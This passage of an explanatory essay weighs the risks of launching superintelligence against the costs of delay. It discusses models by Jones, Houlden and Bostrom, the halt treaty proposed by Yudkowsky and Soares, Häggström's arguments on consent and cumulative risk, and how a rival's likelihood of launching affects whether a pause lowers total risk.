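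| Benefit from each doubling of income | Years until they should stop | Income by then | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much as the last doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

In the second case, people accept only a small risk because extra money soon adds little to their lives. But Jones also found that they would accept far more total risk if AI made them live longer. Extra years would give them more time to enjoy what they already have. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

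Jones's basic model doesn't include safety research, so a pause doesn't make the AI any safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model so that a pause could reduce the danger. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden reported that some pauses were worthwhile after all. As in Bostrom's model, whether a pause is useful depends on what people achieve during it.

### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone, want a treaty with no end date. According to Bostrom, it would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, but only after a long delay to give people time to enhance their own intelligence.

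A person can favor a halt without any concern for future generations. In Bostrom's simple timing model, which leaves them out, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99% and waiting doesn't reduce it. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is over 35 years. Much of the disagreement is thus about how dangerous a launch would be and how quickly research could make it safer, and nobody has reliably measured either. Two people with the same values can want opposite policies if one puts the danger at 5% and the other at 95%.

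A halt also does less harm if useful AI continues without superintelligence. Several readers criticised Bostrom for comparing superintelligence mainly with a world in which people go on ageing as they do now. AI kept as a limited tool could still help find treatments, and every treatment that works reduces the harm of waiting. Bostrom writes that if people knew medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. But he thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely to come quickly. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would also stop research into better algorithms, so it would probably delay more cures than a ban limited to superintelligence.

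Bostrom worries mainly that a halt could go wrong or never end. A ban might push research into military programmes or secret laboratories, and enforcing it everywhere could require oppressive surveillance. Computer chips could keep improving during the ban, so that AI would advance suddenly rather than gradually when the ban ended. Officials might also keep finding reasons to postpone the launch.

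A defender of the halt answered that governments already control nuclear material, and that large data centres are no harder to control at present. Better chips and algorithms would change that by letting people train dangerous systems in smaller, less visible places. This is a reason for a treaty to cover research as well as data centres, but it also makes the treaty harder to enforce. However, the danger of a permanent ban has to be compared with the danger of a mistaken launch, because a later generation could lift a ban but nobody could reverse extinction.

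### Who has agreed to the risk?

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but almost nobody would have a say in the launch of a superintelligence, which would put everyone at risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He also accuses Bostrom of limiting the analysis to one moral perspective as a "deniability clause", which lets him present reckless conclusions and then deny that he recommends them.

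That accusation is partly fair. Bostrom clearly states the limits of his analysis, including that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he finds delays of several years worthwhile in many cases. But he also writes without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, and ends with a slogan that politicians and AI companies could easily use. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it. He is right, but the surgery comparison makes the gamble look more acceptable than it is because it suggests that the patient has agreed.

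In his earlier paper, Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the AI companies, the driver asks the passengers first. With AI, the possible benefits and losses are both much larger, and nobody knows the odds.

A risk that seems tolerable once may not be tolerable if it is repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵). A limit on risk has to cover the whole programme, including what competitors do.

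Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people put others at risk without permission all the time. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and someone with flu may infect a stranger. These examples show that imposing a risk can't always be wrong, because ordinary life would then be impossible. But laws limit the risks that drivers may impose, most people benefit from the same roads, and no driver can kill everyone. The comparison is therefore a good reason to ask how large the risk is and who sets the rules, but it gives little support to letting a company decide alone.

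Häggström accepts that requiring every person's consent would give each of them a veto and stop nearly all large projects. He asks instead for democratic consent, and suggests that companies should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching a superintelligence. Nobody has held a global vote on this, but Häggström thinks opinion polls suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites press reports from 2023 and 2025 on American and British opinion.

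Those reports predate the advances of 2026 and cover only two countries. General support for slowing down also doesn't show what people would choose if they had to weigh a particular risk against a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Governments could use a delay to explain that choice, put it to voters and agree on who should receive the benefits, but the delay alone wouldn't give them the public's consent.

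### What if others go ahead?

A careful company that waits may simply let a careless one launch first. Suppose its system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe now and would have a 10% chance after another year of work. A rival's system has a 30% chance. If q is the probability that the rival launches during that year, the total risk with a pause is:

30% × q + 10% × (1 − q)

This is below 20% as long as q is less than one half. With a one-in-four chance that the rival goes first, waiting reduces the risk from 20% to 15%. With a three-in-four chance, waiting raises it to 25%. (The sum leaves out the people who would die during the year.)

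The argument that someone else will build a faster-thinking AI anyway is sometimes correct, but only if the rival is both likely to go ahead and clearly more dangerous. Each company has a motive to believe this about the others. If two equally careful companies both believe it, both will hurry and build less safe systems than they could have by waiting.

An enforceable agreement would bring q close to zero and restore the full benefit of the extra year. It could be temporary. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. The agreement would be most valuable if it began before either side had a system it might be unable to contain.
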